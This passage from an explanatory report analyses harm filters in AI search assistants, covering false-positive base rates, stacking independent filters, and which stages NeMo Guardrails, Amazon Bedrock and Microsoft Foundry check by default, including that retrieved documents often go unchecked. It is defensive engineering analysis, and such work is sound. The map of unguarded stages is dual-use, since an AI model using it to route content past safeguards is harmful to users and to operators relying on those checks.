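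### When harm is rare

Most people who use a search assistant don't want to hurt anyone. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the 2,088 flagged requests are harmful.

On a test set that is half harmful, about 98% of the same filter's alarms would be correct, so an operator who relies on such a test could expect far too few false alarms in ordinary traffic. For half of the alarms to be correct in ordinary traffic, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers are in that range, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.2% of harmless prompts in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, which included prompts that only sound dangerous.

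Running a second filter on the flagged requests helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first filter's. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct. If it makes the same errors as the first, it would keep all 2,088 alarms, and the share of correct alarms would stay at 4%.

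The share of harmful material also changes along the pipeline. When a malicious query reaches a collection that contains harmful documents, most of the top results may be harmful. If 90% of them are, and the document filter has the same error rates as before, over 99% of its flags are correct. For an ordinary query, a flag is much more likely to be a mistake. The document filter could therefore use a lower threshold when the query looks suspicious, provided the pipeline passes the query's score to it.

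### Where current toolkits put their checks

Many developers use a ready-made toolkit instead of building their own filters. Three widely used ones are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Amazon Bedrock on AWS, and Microsoft Foundry on Azure.

| Toolkit | Where a developer can add a check | What runs by default | Harm check on retrieved text by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Input, retrieved chunks, dialogue, tool calls, output | Only the checks that the developer lists | No |
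| Amazon Bedrock | Input and output, plus any other point through a separate service | Nothing until the developer attaches a guardrail | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Input and output, plus tool calls and tool responses for agents | Input and output | No |

NeMo Guardrails has the most direct support for filtering documents. Its retrieval rails can reject or change a chunk before it reaches the model, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*. However, NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. NVIDIA's tutorial for RAG systems recommends scanning both the retrieved data and the answer, but its sample configuration runs Llama Guard only on the user's input and the model's output, so it doesn't check the retrieved documents for harm.

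The software company Red Hat offers NeMo Guardrails as a service. According to its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the chat service checks the input and the output, and developers can use a separate service to check retrieved text.

On Amazon Bedrock, a guardrail attached to a document collection applies to the input and the generated response but not to the retrieved references, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that embedding and reranking models don't support guardrails, so a developer can't attach one at those stages either.

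AWS has since made it easier to filter at other positions. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that runs a single check at any point in an agent's loop. The service returns severity and confidence scores, and the developer decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. With scores from several stages, a developer could require two checks to agree or lower the document threshold after a suspicious query.

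Microsoft turns on more by default. Its standard policy checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks anything of medium severity or above. Microsoft also offers two optional checks for retrieved documents that the developer has marked with tags. One looks for hidden instructions and the other tests whether the answer agrees with the documents, but neither checks the documents for harmful content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* shows that both are off by default in the older version of the portal.

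The prompt harm filter scans the latest user message. If a developer pastes retrieved pages into that message, the filter may scan them along with the question, and a toxicologist could get an error because of a page she didn't write. If the developer puts the pages in the system message instead, the filter apparently doesn't scan them.

Agents on Foundry can check tool responses for harm, which would include search results. Microsoft still labels this feature a preview, and the developer has to configure it. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so an agent with controls only for input and output gets no check on what its searches return.

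Microsoft estimates that each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that searches three times and has checks at all four points runs eight checks: one on the input, three on the searches, three on the results and one on the answer. If the checks run one after another, they add about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

None of Microsoft's four harm categories covers a page that wrongly recommends ice for burns. Microsoft's check for agreement with the documents wouldn't help, and neither would AlignScore, the fact-checking model in NVIDIA's tutorial. Both compare the answer with the retrieved text, so an answer that repeats the page's advice would pass.
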